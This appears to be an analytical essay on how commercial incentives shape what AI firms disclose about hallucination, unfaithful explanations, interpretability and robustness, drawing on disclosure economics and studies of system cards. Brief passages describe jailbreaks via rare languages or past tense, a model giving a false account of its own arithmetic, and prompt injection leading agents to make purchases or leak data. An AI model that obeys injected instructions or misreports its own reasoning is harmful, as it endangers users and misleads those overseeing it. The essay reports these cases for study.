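# How commercial incentives shape what AI firms say about interpretability and safety limitations

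## The faults, the documents and the readers

Companies that develop and sell artificial intelligence (AI) describe the weaknesses of their products in documents ranging from advertisements and contracts to investor filings. Most of these products use language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text in response to requests. Four weaknesses have proved hard to remove. The models produce falsehoods presented as fact. They produce accounts of their reasoning that do not match how they reached an answer. Nobody can explain well how their internal workings produce their behaviour, and they can fail when the input is unusual or designed to make them fail. The firms know this, and their own researchers have documented much of it. When a firm describes a known fault to customers, investors or regulators, it chooses what to state, omit, measure and emphasise,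 which is called framing. Firms have money at stake in these choices, but it is hard to find out how far that explains them.

### The four faults

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an everyday example. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. Such answers are worded just like true ones. The chatbot could have declined to answer or said that it did not know, which researchers call abstention. OpenAI argues that the usual tests discourage abstention because they count only correct answers, so a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns none.

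Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, though it may leave out the rest. They report that Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the work went through something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That explanation would satisfy a child using a tutoring app, even though it leaves out the lookup step. The chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its final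 answer, may also be unfaithful.

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, as Lindsey and colleagues did for one sum. The fault is that researchers can do little of this yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote to inform governments, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, and their techniques need major simplifying assumptions. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort claims, the model marks one as suspicious, and the customer asks why. The model will readily produce a reason, but that reason may be no more faithful than the claim to have carried digits, and neither the insurer nor the developer can find the real reason by examining the model's internal workings.

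Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly under unusual, changed or hostile input. A shop's chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in a language that was rare in its training data, or when the user puts it in the past tense. The *International AI Safety Report* records both kinds of failure in language models. Specialists define robustness differently. A survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), separates robustness (staying reliable under bad conditions) from safety (not causing harm) and treats robustness as often necessary for safety but never enough. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* combines the two, defining robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. A vendor who calls a product "robust" could therefore mean that it stays reliable under bad conditions or that it behaves safely.

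Economists distinguish search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. The distinction goes back to a 1970 article by Nelson, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to datasets, whose accuracy nobody can verify from the file alone. Language models are at least as hard to judge before purchase. To measure hallucination, a buyer needs many questions from its own line of work with correct answers, and a buyer who had all the answers would have less need of the model. Testing faithfulness takes controlled experiments or access to the model's internals, which the sellers of many leading models keep closed. Developers still largely cannot interpret their own models, so buyers cannot either. Robustness tests cover only the unusual inputs that testers thought to include.

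A large company can run a trial for a few weeks, which helps mostly with hallucination, but users who don't check a false answer can still come away satisfied. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI as a market where sellers know more than buyers, points out that users often cannot verify a system's quality even after using it. It cites experimental evidence that explanations can make users worse at checking.

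### What firms publish, and for whom

The buyer therefore depends on what the seller writes, and the seller writes several documents for different readers. The penalties outlined below are those under US law.

| Document | Usual readers | What a false statement can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Consumers; managers who choose software | The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can order the firm to stop and in some cases to pay. Competitors can sue. |
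| Whitepaper (explains a product in technical terms to prospective buyers) | Technical and purchasing staff | The same rules on deception apply. A customer who relied on the paper can sue for misrepresentation, though many contracts exclude earlier statements. |
| System card (the developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards) | Researchers, journalists, officials, some technical customers | Rules on deception may reach it. A California law of 2025 provides for up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. |
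| Terms of service | Lawyers; customers, mostly after something has gone wrong | A court may refuse to enforce a misleading term, and a regulator may treat it as deceptive. |
| Prospectus (filed before a firm sells shares to the public) | Investors, analysts, the markets regulator | Buyers of the shares can sue over material falsehoods without proving intent. A wilful falsehood is a crime. |

Unlike the other documents, the prospectus exposes the firm to lawsuits from investors over material omissions as well as falsehoods. The lawyers who draft its "risk factors" section therefore have a strong reason to add more risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that this long list contains little about the risks to everyone else. The list's length is poor evidence of candour, because a warning in a prospectus protects the firm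 that gives it. Terms of service also protect the firm, on a smaller scale, since a clause telling customers to check the output moves part of the risk of hallucination onto them.

An official filing does not carry an official guarantee either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, bears the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

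A system card has more technical detail about faults than any of the other documents, but it carries the weakest sanctions, except on the few matters that statutes cover. It is still largely voluntary disclosure, which is information a seller may give or withhold. The developer selects the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results.

### The interests at stake

Selling to companies and public bodies encourages AI firms to be reassuring, although a bank with its own auditors may well prefer a vendor that documents its failures. A share offering encourages large claims for the technology, alongside a long list of risks. A firm also gains if regulators believe it can police itself. Skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about where AI is going, so a reputation for caution helps a firm hire them.

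Competition makes these problems worse. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that a firm that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a faulty system falls on people who neither made nor bought it.

A company can also sincerely believe what it has a commercial interest in saying. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. On the cover of its prospectus, it presents this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Some readers will see that as advertising to investors and others as fair notice that profit will not always come first, and it may be both.

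### Four acts that look alike

Lying means asserting what one believes to be false. A vendor that had measured frequent hallucinations but advertised a product that "never makes things up" would be lying. If it had made the same claim without measuring anything, it would be careless and possibly liable, but not lying.

A document can omit information and still contain only true sentences. AI companies usually disclose little about the data they use to train their models. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that they have legitimate reasons for this, including intellectual property and security, but adds that withholding this information can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell from the omission alone which explanation applies.

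A firm that chooses a flattering measure publishes a true number that doesn't measure what the reader wants to know. OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini was slightly more accurate, with 24% right against 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini hardly ever abstained, and it got 75% wrong. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. Among only the questions each model tried to answer, the error rates were about 76% and 54%. All these numbers are correct. OpenAI prefers the plain error rate, and it has a good case, since a confident falsehood usually does more damage than a blank. Of the three measures, the plain error rate also gives OpenAI's newer model its largest lead.

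Lastly, a firm can publicise a fault because it impresses people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added: "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Investors who are about to pay for the most valuable companies in history want to hear that the technology is the most powerful in history, and a machine that can end civilisation can presumably also handle routine office tasks. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sale "intentional or not", so the claim is about their effect and leaves motive open. That is prudent, because someone leaving a company has less to gain from its share price than those who stay.

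Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses the same habit under the name "criti-hype", in connection with an essay by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society. However, the suspicion only fits dangers that imply power. It is hard to see how a firm could boast of an invented birthday, for example, because that error doesn't imply any.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In a prospectus, this warning may be sincere and is certainly a legal precaution, but some readers will also take it as a sign of how powerful the technology is.

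### "Safetywashing"

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a product, firm or line of research as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", the charge that a company pretends to care more about the environment than it does. Eric Reicin, who heads the US self-regulatory body BBB National Programs, lists several such derivatives, including "AI washing" and "healthwashing".

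The 2022 online essay *Safetywashing* proposed the term for AI. It opens with the claim that the oil company Chevron spends little on a small butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The essay argues that as AI safety attracts more money and people, more firms will have reason to misrepresent their work as part of the field. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018, so the essay probably did more to spread the term than to invent it. In 2024 a research paper extended the term to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

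The essay is more careful than many later uses of its title. The writer accepts that greenwashing often does some good, and that some hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about the environment. The only AI example is a company that described its plan to train models to operate other software as the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer admits in a footnote that he or she had spoken to nobody at the company and knew only what was on its website.

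That concession points to the main objection, which is that AI safety has no agreed measure. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions and compare the figure with its advertising, but has no equivalent figure for AI safety. Someone who fears human extinction may sincerely consider work on biased answers a distraction, even if the team doing it sincerely considers it safety work. The charge of "safetywashing" then means only that the team disagrees with the accuser about what matters. One can answer that some environmental claims are also hard to measure, and that the charge still has force when it concerns a specific statement, such as a hallucination rate or a promised test. It is very hard to prove when it concerns a firm's general appearance of responsibility.

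Attempts to grade firms have the same problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes an index from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and the French firm Mistral failed. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies for releasing models that customers can adapt and control themselves. The objection obviously serves Mistral's interests, but it may still be sound. The grades are also hard to use for comparing what firms say with what they do, because they rest largely on public policies, published research and company disclosures, and a firm that writes more about safety gives the reviewers more to credit.

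### From a gap to a motive

Showing that a product falls short of a definite claim does not prove that the firm distorted the truth to sell it. The firm may not have known about the problem, since developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. Or it may have withheld details for security, because a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard would help people defeat it.

A firm may also have missed a fault because its tests were too crude to show it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. A vendor that made this change, ran the usual tests and announced that quality was unaffected would be making a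 false claim that happened to help sales, without intending to deceive anyone.

Honest errors can favour a firm's product just as commercially motivated ones do, so the direction of the errors does not reliably show the motive. The *International AI Safety Report* says that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, partly because models can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. A firm that reported its benchmark results in good faith would therefore still tend to oversell its product.

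Evidence of what the firm knew at the time is more telling. It can come from internal records, or from two of the firm's documents from the same month, if one describes a fault that the other leaves out. In the second case, the firm can hardly claim it didn't know about the fault, and it cannot cite security as a reason for leaving out something it has already published. It can still answer that the law required the disclosure in only one of the documents, or that readers of the other had no use for it.

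## What economic theory predicts about disclosing faults

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a firm that cares only about profit would still disclose everything about its product that matters to the buyer, including its faults. These conditions are demanding. If an AI firm stays silent about a fault, at least one of the conditions does not hold, and knowing which one helps to identify the firm's motive.

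### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100, and they know that the seller has counted. The seller cannot lie but may say nothing, or only "at least three". A sensible buyer takes silence to mean an empty box, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller may as well give the true number. Grossman's seller is a monopolist that sells to each customer only once, which is the case where a seller has most to gain from misleading people.

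The same reasoning applies to a market with many sellers. Suppose AI products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. Every seller knows its own score and can prove it for free.

Suppose vendors' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers value each point at $1. If every vendor stays silent, buyers expect a score of 50 and pay $50, so every vendor above 50 does better by publishing its score. The remaining silent vendors average 25, so the price of a product without a published score falls to $25. Vendors between 25 and 50 then publish, the price falls to $12.50, and so on. If only vendors scoring below t stay silent, their products are worth t/2 dollars on average, but a vendor just below t could get almost t dollars by publishing. Only a cut-off of zero is therefore stable. Economists call this unravelling.

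Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom then changes the model so that the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman now reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer runs 40 benchmarks and puts the best eight in its launch announcement, readers who know that there were 40 will not be misled by the selection, but those who think there were only eight will overrate the model.

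Milgrom is open about how much this assumes. In effect, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

### What keeps firms silent

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia modelled what happens when disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing a provable score costs $10. A vendor at the cut-off t earns t − 10 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. The two are equal when t = 20, so vendors below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay them $10, the average value of their products. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of $50 nobody publishes.

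AI firms face disclosure costs of the kind Verrecchia describes, which fall on a firm whether its result is good or bad. They must pay for careful tests, they fear helping competitors, and a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses security problems alongside damage to a developer's reputation, and suggests that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal inadequate safeguards. But damage to reputation isn't a cost of this kind, because it comes from buyers learning of a bad result, which sceptical buyers would have assumed anyway if the firm had said nothing.

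Liability is harder to classify because a lawsuit over an admitted weakness costs more than the lost sales, and a worse weakness probably brings a bigger lawsuit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legally protecting firms that report risks, because firms may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

Higher verification costs do not always reduce disclosure. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), buyers interpret what they read with some error, and small verification costs then no longer prevent full disclosure. At higher costs, the model has two possible outcomes, and in one of them firms may disclose more as the cost rises. An AI firm that cites the expense of testing therefore gives a possible reason for its silence, but not necessarily a sufficient one.

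Buyers may also be unsure whether the seller has anything to disclose, a possibility that Ronald Dye modelled in 1985. Take 100 vendors that have not tested their products and 100 that have, and let publication be free again. The untested products are worth 50 on average. At a cut-off of t, the silent group consists of all 100 untested vendors and t tested ones, whose products are worth t/2 on average. A tested vendor at the cut-off is indifferent when its own score equals the average of the silent group:

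(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t) = t

The cut-off is about 41, so tested vendors with scores below 41 can withhold them and be mistaken for vendors that never tested. If only one vendor in ten has not tested, the cut-off is still about 24.

Dye's model fits AI well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that four of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. An outsider cannot tell from that count which of the other nine had bad results and which had no results at all. Firms often don't know the answers to questions about faithfulness and interpretability, so silence on these topics is weak evidence that they are hiding something. In Dye's model, a firm would still want to test, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. In practice, a withheld result may come out in court, so some firms may prefer not to run the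 test.

Unravelling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's boast, and so is "robust" when the vendor doesn't say against what. If sellers can make only such claims, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they pay the same for both.

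Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss needn't prove anything about past cases. A buyer with a full warranty can ignore quality, and should suspect a seller who offers less. An AI vendor could in principle pay compensation for each hallucination, but a false answer that nobody notices would trigger no payment. Customers also affect the error rate through the questions they ask and the data they supply. Full cover is then no longer the best contract, so a limited warranty may be reasonable even for a good product. Insurance is also limited. *Three Ceilings* (2026), on liability in markets for expert services, puts the available AI liability cover at roughly $10 million to $25 million per risk, from a handful of insurers. The lack of a warranty is therefore weaker evidence against an AI product than against a car.

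Finally, some buyers don't read silence as bad news. Suppose publication is free and every vendor has tested, but half the buyers naively assume that an unlabelled product is average and worth $50. The others correctly estimate its worth at t/2, where t is the cut-off below which vendors stay silent. If a silent vendor earns the average of what the two groups will pay, it gets 25 + t/4. Setting this equal to t gives a cut-off of about 33, so the naive buyers pay $50 for products worth about $17 on average. If publishing also costs $10, then t − 10 = 25 + t/4, and the cut-off rises to about 47.

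Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, looked for this kind of naivety in the laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer they came, and senders earned more the higher the guess. If everyone reasons as Grossman's buyers do, senders with a 5 reveal it, then those with a 4, and so on down, until silence can only mean 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and the higher they expected receivers to guess after silence, the more they withheld.

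A receiver who learns the number after every round can discover that silence meant a low one, but a language model user who never checks a false answer learns nothing from it. Similarly, in Erlei and colleagues' simulated AI market, when participants had no information about quality and bad systems were common, they relied on AI even where it hurt their results, and they learned only a little over ten rounds. The participants weren't interpreting a seller's decision to stay silent, though, so the experiment shows poor judgement under uncertainty more directly than it shows naivety about motives.

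### Reasons to publicise a fault

In the models above, firms reveal faults only because buyers would otherwise assume worse. A firm may also disclose a fault to look honest. Under Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, this can work only if the signal costs a dishonest firm more than an honest one.

In a simple example, two vendors have the same hallucination rate, but one has also exaggerated its product's robustness. Admitting the hallucinations costs each vendor $5 million in sales. It also encourages customers to run their own tests, which would expose the exaggeration and cost the second vendor another $10 million. If a reputation for honesty is worth $8 million, only the honest vendor gains by admitting the fault, so the admission gives customers reason to believe its other claims. Both vendors will print "AI can make mistakes" because it costs them almost nothing, so customers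 learn nothing about either vendor from it.

*Three Ceilings* applies this reasoning to system cards and audits, and argues that they cannot fully separate good firms from bad ones if both pay the same for them. This objection is strong against documents that mainly describe procedures. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) adds that generative AI has made sophisticated descriptions of a company's technology cheap to produce, whatever the technology can do. The objection is weaker against results that outsiders can check. In the example with a $10 cost, every vendor pays the same to publish, yet those above 20 still distinguish themselves, because a bad vendor cannot prove a good score however much it spends.

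Firms may admit faults for reasons other than unusual honesty. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), each firm privately knows what disclosure would cost it, and some firms benefit from disclosing. Uncertainty about these costs can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically. A developer might publish a fault to attract researchers or because a large customer insisted, and readers who don't know the reason may give the developer too much credit for honesty.

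Publicising danger works differently because, as Serazio argues, a warning can also be advertising. A firm gains from such a warning when readers will pay for a powerful model and expect others to suffer most of the harm. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that labs have warned of extreme danger for years while their business has grown.

A lab's warning that its model is dangerous is weak evidence that the model is capable, since a lab with a mediocre model can issue the same warning. Withholding the model from sale is not much more convincing, because a lab with a mediocre model has little revenue to lose. Outside testers who confirm the dangerous ability provide much better evidence.

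### One statement for several audiences

The unravelling argument assumes that everyone agrees on which news is good. Customers, investors and regulators can all read what AI firms publish, and these groups may want opposite things. Robert Gertner, Robert Gibbons and David Scharfstein studied a related problem in *Simultaneous Signaling to the Capital and Product Markets* (1987).

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of lab, whose models have danger scores of 20 and 80, and a regulator intervenes when it estimates a score above 60. If every lab is vague, the regulator estimates 50 and does nothing. If the regulator were the only audience, the safer labs would publish their scores, and the regulator could infer that the silent labs were dangerous. But if investors take a low score as a sign of a weak model, the safer labs also have a reason to keep quiet. The dangerous labs would like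 to impress investors but would lose more from regulation. Both kinds will then say something like "powerful models carry risks that we take seriously". A reader who wants to assume the worst about a vague lab therefore has to decide whose view to take, because a high score is bad news for the regulator and a low score is bad news for investors.

A firm can have a good reason to be vague. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that firms at least report whether a model crosses a capability threshold, without giving exact figures that could raise security concerns. In theory, readers assume the worst that a vague statement allows, so they should take "below the threshold" to mean only just below it. But readers who accept the security reason cannot draw that conclusion, so a firm with a narrow margin looks the same to them as one with a wide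 margin.

### Models of competing AI developers

Several models from 2026 apply these ideas directly to AI firms. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each lab gains if the other slows down, so each suspects that the other's evidence exaggerates the danger. This differs from Grossman's model, in which buyers suspect that a silent seller has bad news.

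In the model, labs fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A lab that selects its evidence to make a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in all shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them itself. Advertising danger may therefore impress investors but make other labs harder to persuade.

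Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, study customers instead. A credence good is one whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using it. Two providers each choose a low-quality or a high-quality model. The better model makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to build and run. Its provider can buy truthful certification, which only some users understand. Everybody notices the slower speed. The average advantage that users see in the better model is

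Δ = λv − ℓ

where λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, v is the value of the added reliability and ℓ is the inconvenience of the slower speed. If the reliability is worth $10, the inconvenience is $4 and 40% of users understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is zero. The better model is really worth $6 more to each user, before counting what it costs to produce.

Zhang and colleagues identify a "quality trap", a range of development costs at which both providers offer the low-quality model even though society would be better off if one of them offered the better one. The trap occurs even though nobody lies and the certificate is accurate. Standardised certificates help by increasing the share of users who understand them, while liability makes low quality more expensive for the provider. The model leaves out what users infer from a missing certificate. If they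 read it as bad news, as buyers do in Grossman's model, the trap would presumably shrink. The model also shows only that a trap is possible, and development costs in real markets may fall outside the range where it occurs.

Other economic models concern what firms learn about the technology and have less direct implications for admitting faults. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay entering the market to learn from its rivals' experiments. If a fault in one firm's AI model is likely to appear in another's, a firm that publishes the fault gives its rivals information it paid to obtain.

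Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative calibration, the period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months when three labs race and 69 months under a common limit on research. Because the result concerns capability findings and requires every lab to publish, it gives a single lab no reason to publish its failures alone.

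### Predictions that evidence could contradict

1. Firms disclose more about faults that outsiders can measure cheaply. They should publish more figures on hallucination than on faithfulness, which is harder to test. Equal detail on both would count against this, provided the firms had tested both.

2. Products with no published result perform worse, on average, than comparable products with one. Verrecchia's costs, Dye's untested firms and naive buyers all lead to this prediction. If independent testers found no difference, selective silence would be a poor explanation, and firms might simply not be testing.

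3. A firm discloses more to readers who are likely to notice an omission. Its documents for technical buyers should describe known faults more fully than its consumer advertising does, even where the law treats the two alike. Similar accounts in both would contradict the prediction.

4. Firms give more publicity to dangers that imply capability than to equally serious faults that imply incompetence, especially when they are raising money. The prediction fails if they publicise both equally, or if their warnings become quieter when investors are paying most attention.

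5. When a rule requires firms to test but leaves publication voluntary, more of them publish. Silence no longer suggests that a firm may not have tested, so hiding a poor result becomes harder. If such a rule left the share of tested firms that publish unchanged, doubt about testing was probably not what had kept them silent.

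## Studies of system cards and corporate safety statements

Several groups of researchers have read dozens or hundreds of company documents using a stated method, because a single evasive document cannot show how companies usually describe their faults. Most found that companies report their products' abilities more fully than their limitations. The groups disagree about which companies are the most open, partly because they ask different questions.

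### What companies mean by "safety"

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents, excluding marketing and anything by outside authors. Of these, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion pieces, and nine gave guidance or presented research. Two of the researchers developed labels for recurring topics and turns of phrase, and one then applied the labels to all 75 documents.

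The companies write at length about responsibility for preventing harm, which they divide among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but they are vague about who should answer for harm that has already happened. Google, for instance, advised governments to be cautious about liability for AI and to change the general rules only after thorough research showed that existing law was failing. Anthropic wanted any regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

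The companies also describe safety as work that nobody can finish before release. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and described a policy of releasing new systems gradually and learning from how people use them. De and colleagues argue that such statements give companies leeway when something goes wrong. They may be right about the effect, but OpenAI's statement is true, because no laboratory can anticipate everything that millions of users will try. A company could publish the same sentence whether it released early purely for profit or sincerely wanted to learn from a cautious release.

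This method identifies patterns of wording but does not measure how common they are. It therefore cannot show whether companies write more about dangers that make AI seem powerful than about embarrassing errors, although Anthropic did compare AI testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations. The researchers excluded marketing, where commercial pressure on wording is probably strongest, and dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They also defined safety broadly, to include equal access, transparency and accountability. Someone who defines safety as the absence of accidents would find fewer gaps in the same 75 documents.

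### Abilities before limitations

Researchers have a firmer standard when a company has made a promise, because they can compare what it publishes with what it said it would publish. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores the companies on what they themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average total was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

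Seven of the questions concern public reporting:

| What the company reported | Companies (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Abilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations specific to the model | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Risks to society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | 5 |

Wang and colleagues write that market forces clearly encourage companies to report their models' abilities. A list of forbidden uses is easy to write, and it shifts some responsibility onto the user. Test results take more work to produce and can embarrass the company, and few companies published them.

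The question about limitations covers only those specific to the model, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not count. OpenAI had the highest total but failed this question because the researchers judged that the system card for its o1 model discussed several safety challenges without describing the model's limitations comprehensively. Adobe passed with a list of known limitations of its image generator, Firefly. A pass therefore shows that a company has published something that qualifies, but it is a poor guide to how much a customer could learn from what was published.

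Small scoring decisions can also change the results. Nvidia had published safety test results, but it got no credit for reporting safety evaluations because none of the tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), while its main text gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The lower average gives it zero, and the higher one gives it full marks on the grounds that it does not develop leading models.

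A company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention security as one possible reason. Security is a weak excuse for silence about limitations, though, because the companies had promised to publish them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third in a yearly series, covers a wider range of subjects, from training data to energy use. Its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 questions, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the drop is probably due to changes in the questions, because the researchers wrote 55 new ones, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from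 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The index is less useful for studying hallucination or interpretability. Earlier editions had separate questions on limitations, but the 2025 edition merges them with risks, and none of its 100 questions mentions either topic by name. A company could therefore earn points for testing whether its model helps people build weapons without disclosing how often the model invents facts. Companies averaged 13.8 points on the 30 questions about the model itself, which include its abilities, risks and safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or how they reduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model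 that has already seen the answers gets a misleadingly high score.

The same imbalance appears on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and individuals share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 of the site's model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most downloaded models. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety. But the safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed.

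Chae and colleagues measured the depth of the cards by counting safety-related words, so a card could score well just by repeating "security". Still, the count depended mostly on which organisation had written the card and had almost no connection with how often people downloaded the model. Popularity alone does not seem to push publishers to disclose more. Many models on the site are also free, and some come from people with nothing to sell, so publishers evidently can give thin accounts of limitations without a sales motive. Testing for faults is laborious, and researchers usually get more credit for what a model can do.

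### Products built on models

Customers usually buy a product that combines a model with other parts, such as search tools, memory, filters and access controls. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards focus on the model and omit these parts, and that few companies update their cards to record failures after release.

AI agents carry out tasks such as booking travel or issuing invoices with limited supervision. The AI Agent Index, led by the University of Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Its researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, using public information and correspondence with developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no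 internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testers for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Leon Staufer, who led the latest update, says developers disclose much more about abilities than about safety, and calls this a weaker form of "safety washing". Staufer adds that many rely on the safety work done on the underlying model. This is not unreasonable, since almost all the agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the cards for those models cover some of the same risks. But they do not cover the risks that the agent adds. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might hide a malicious instruction on a web page. A chatbot that can only write text may respond with a strange answer, while an agent may make a purchase or hand over private data. The researchers found documented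 weaknesses to prompt injection for only two of the 30 agents.

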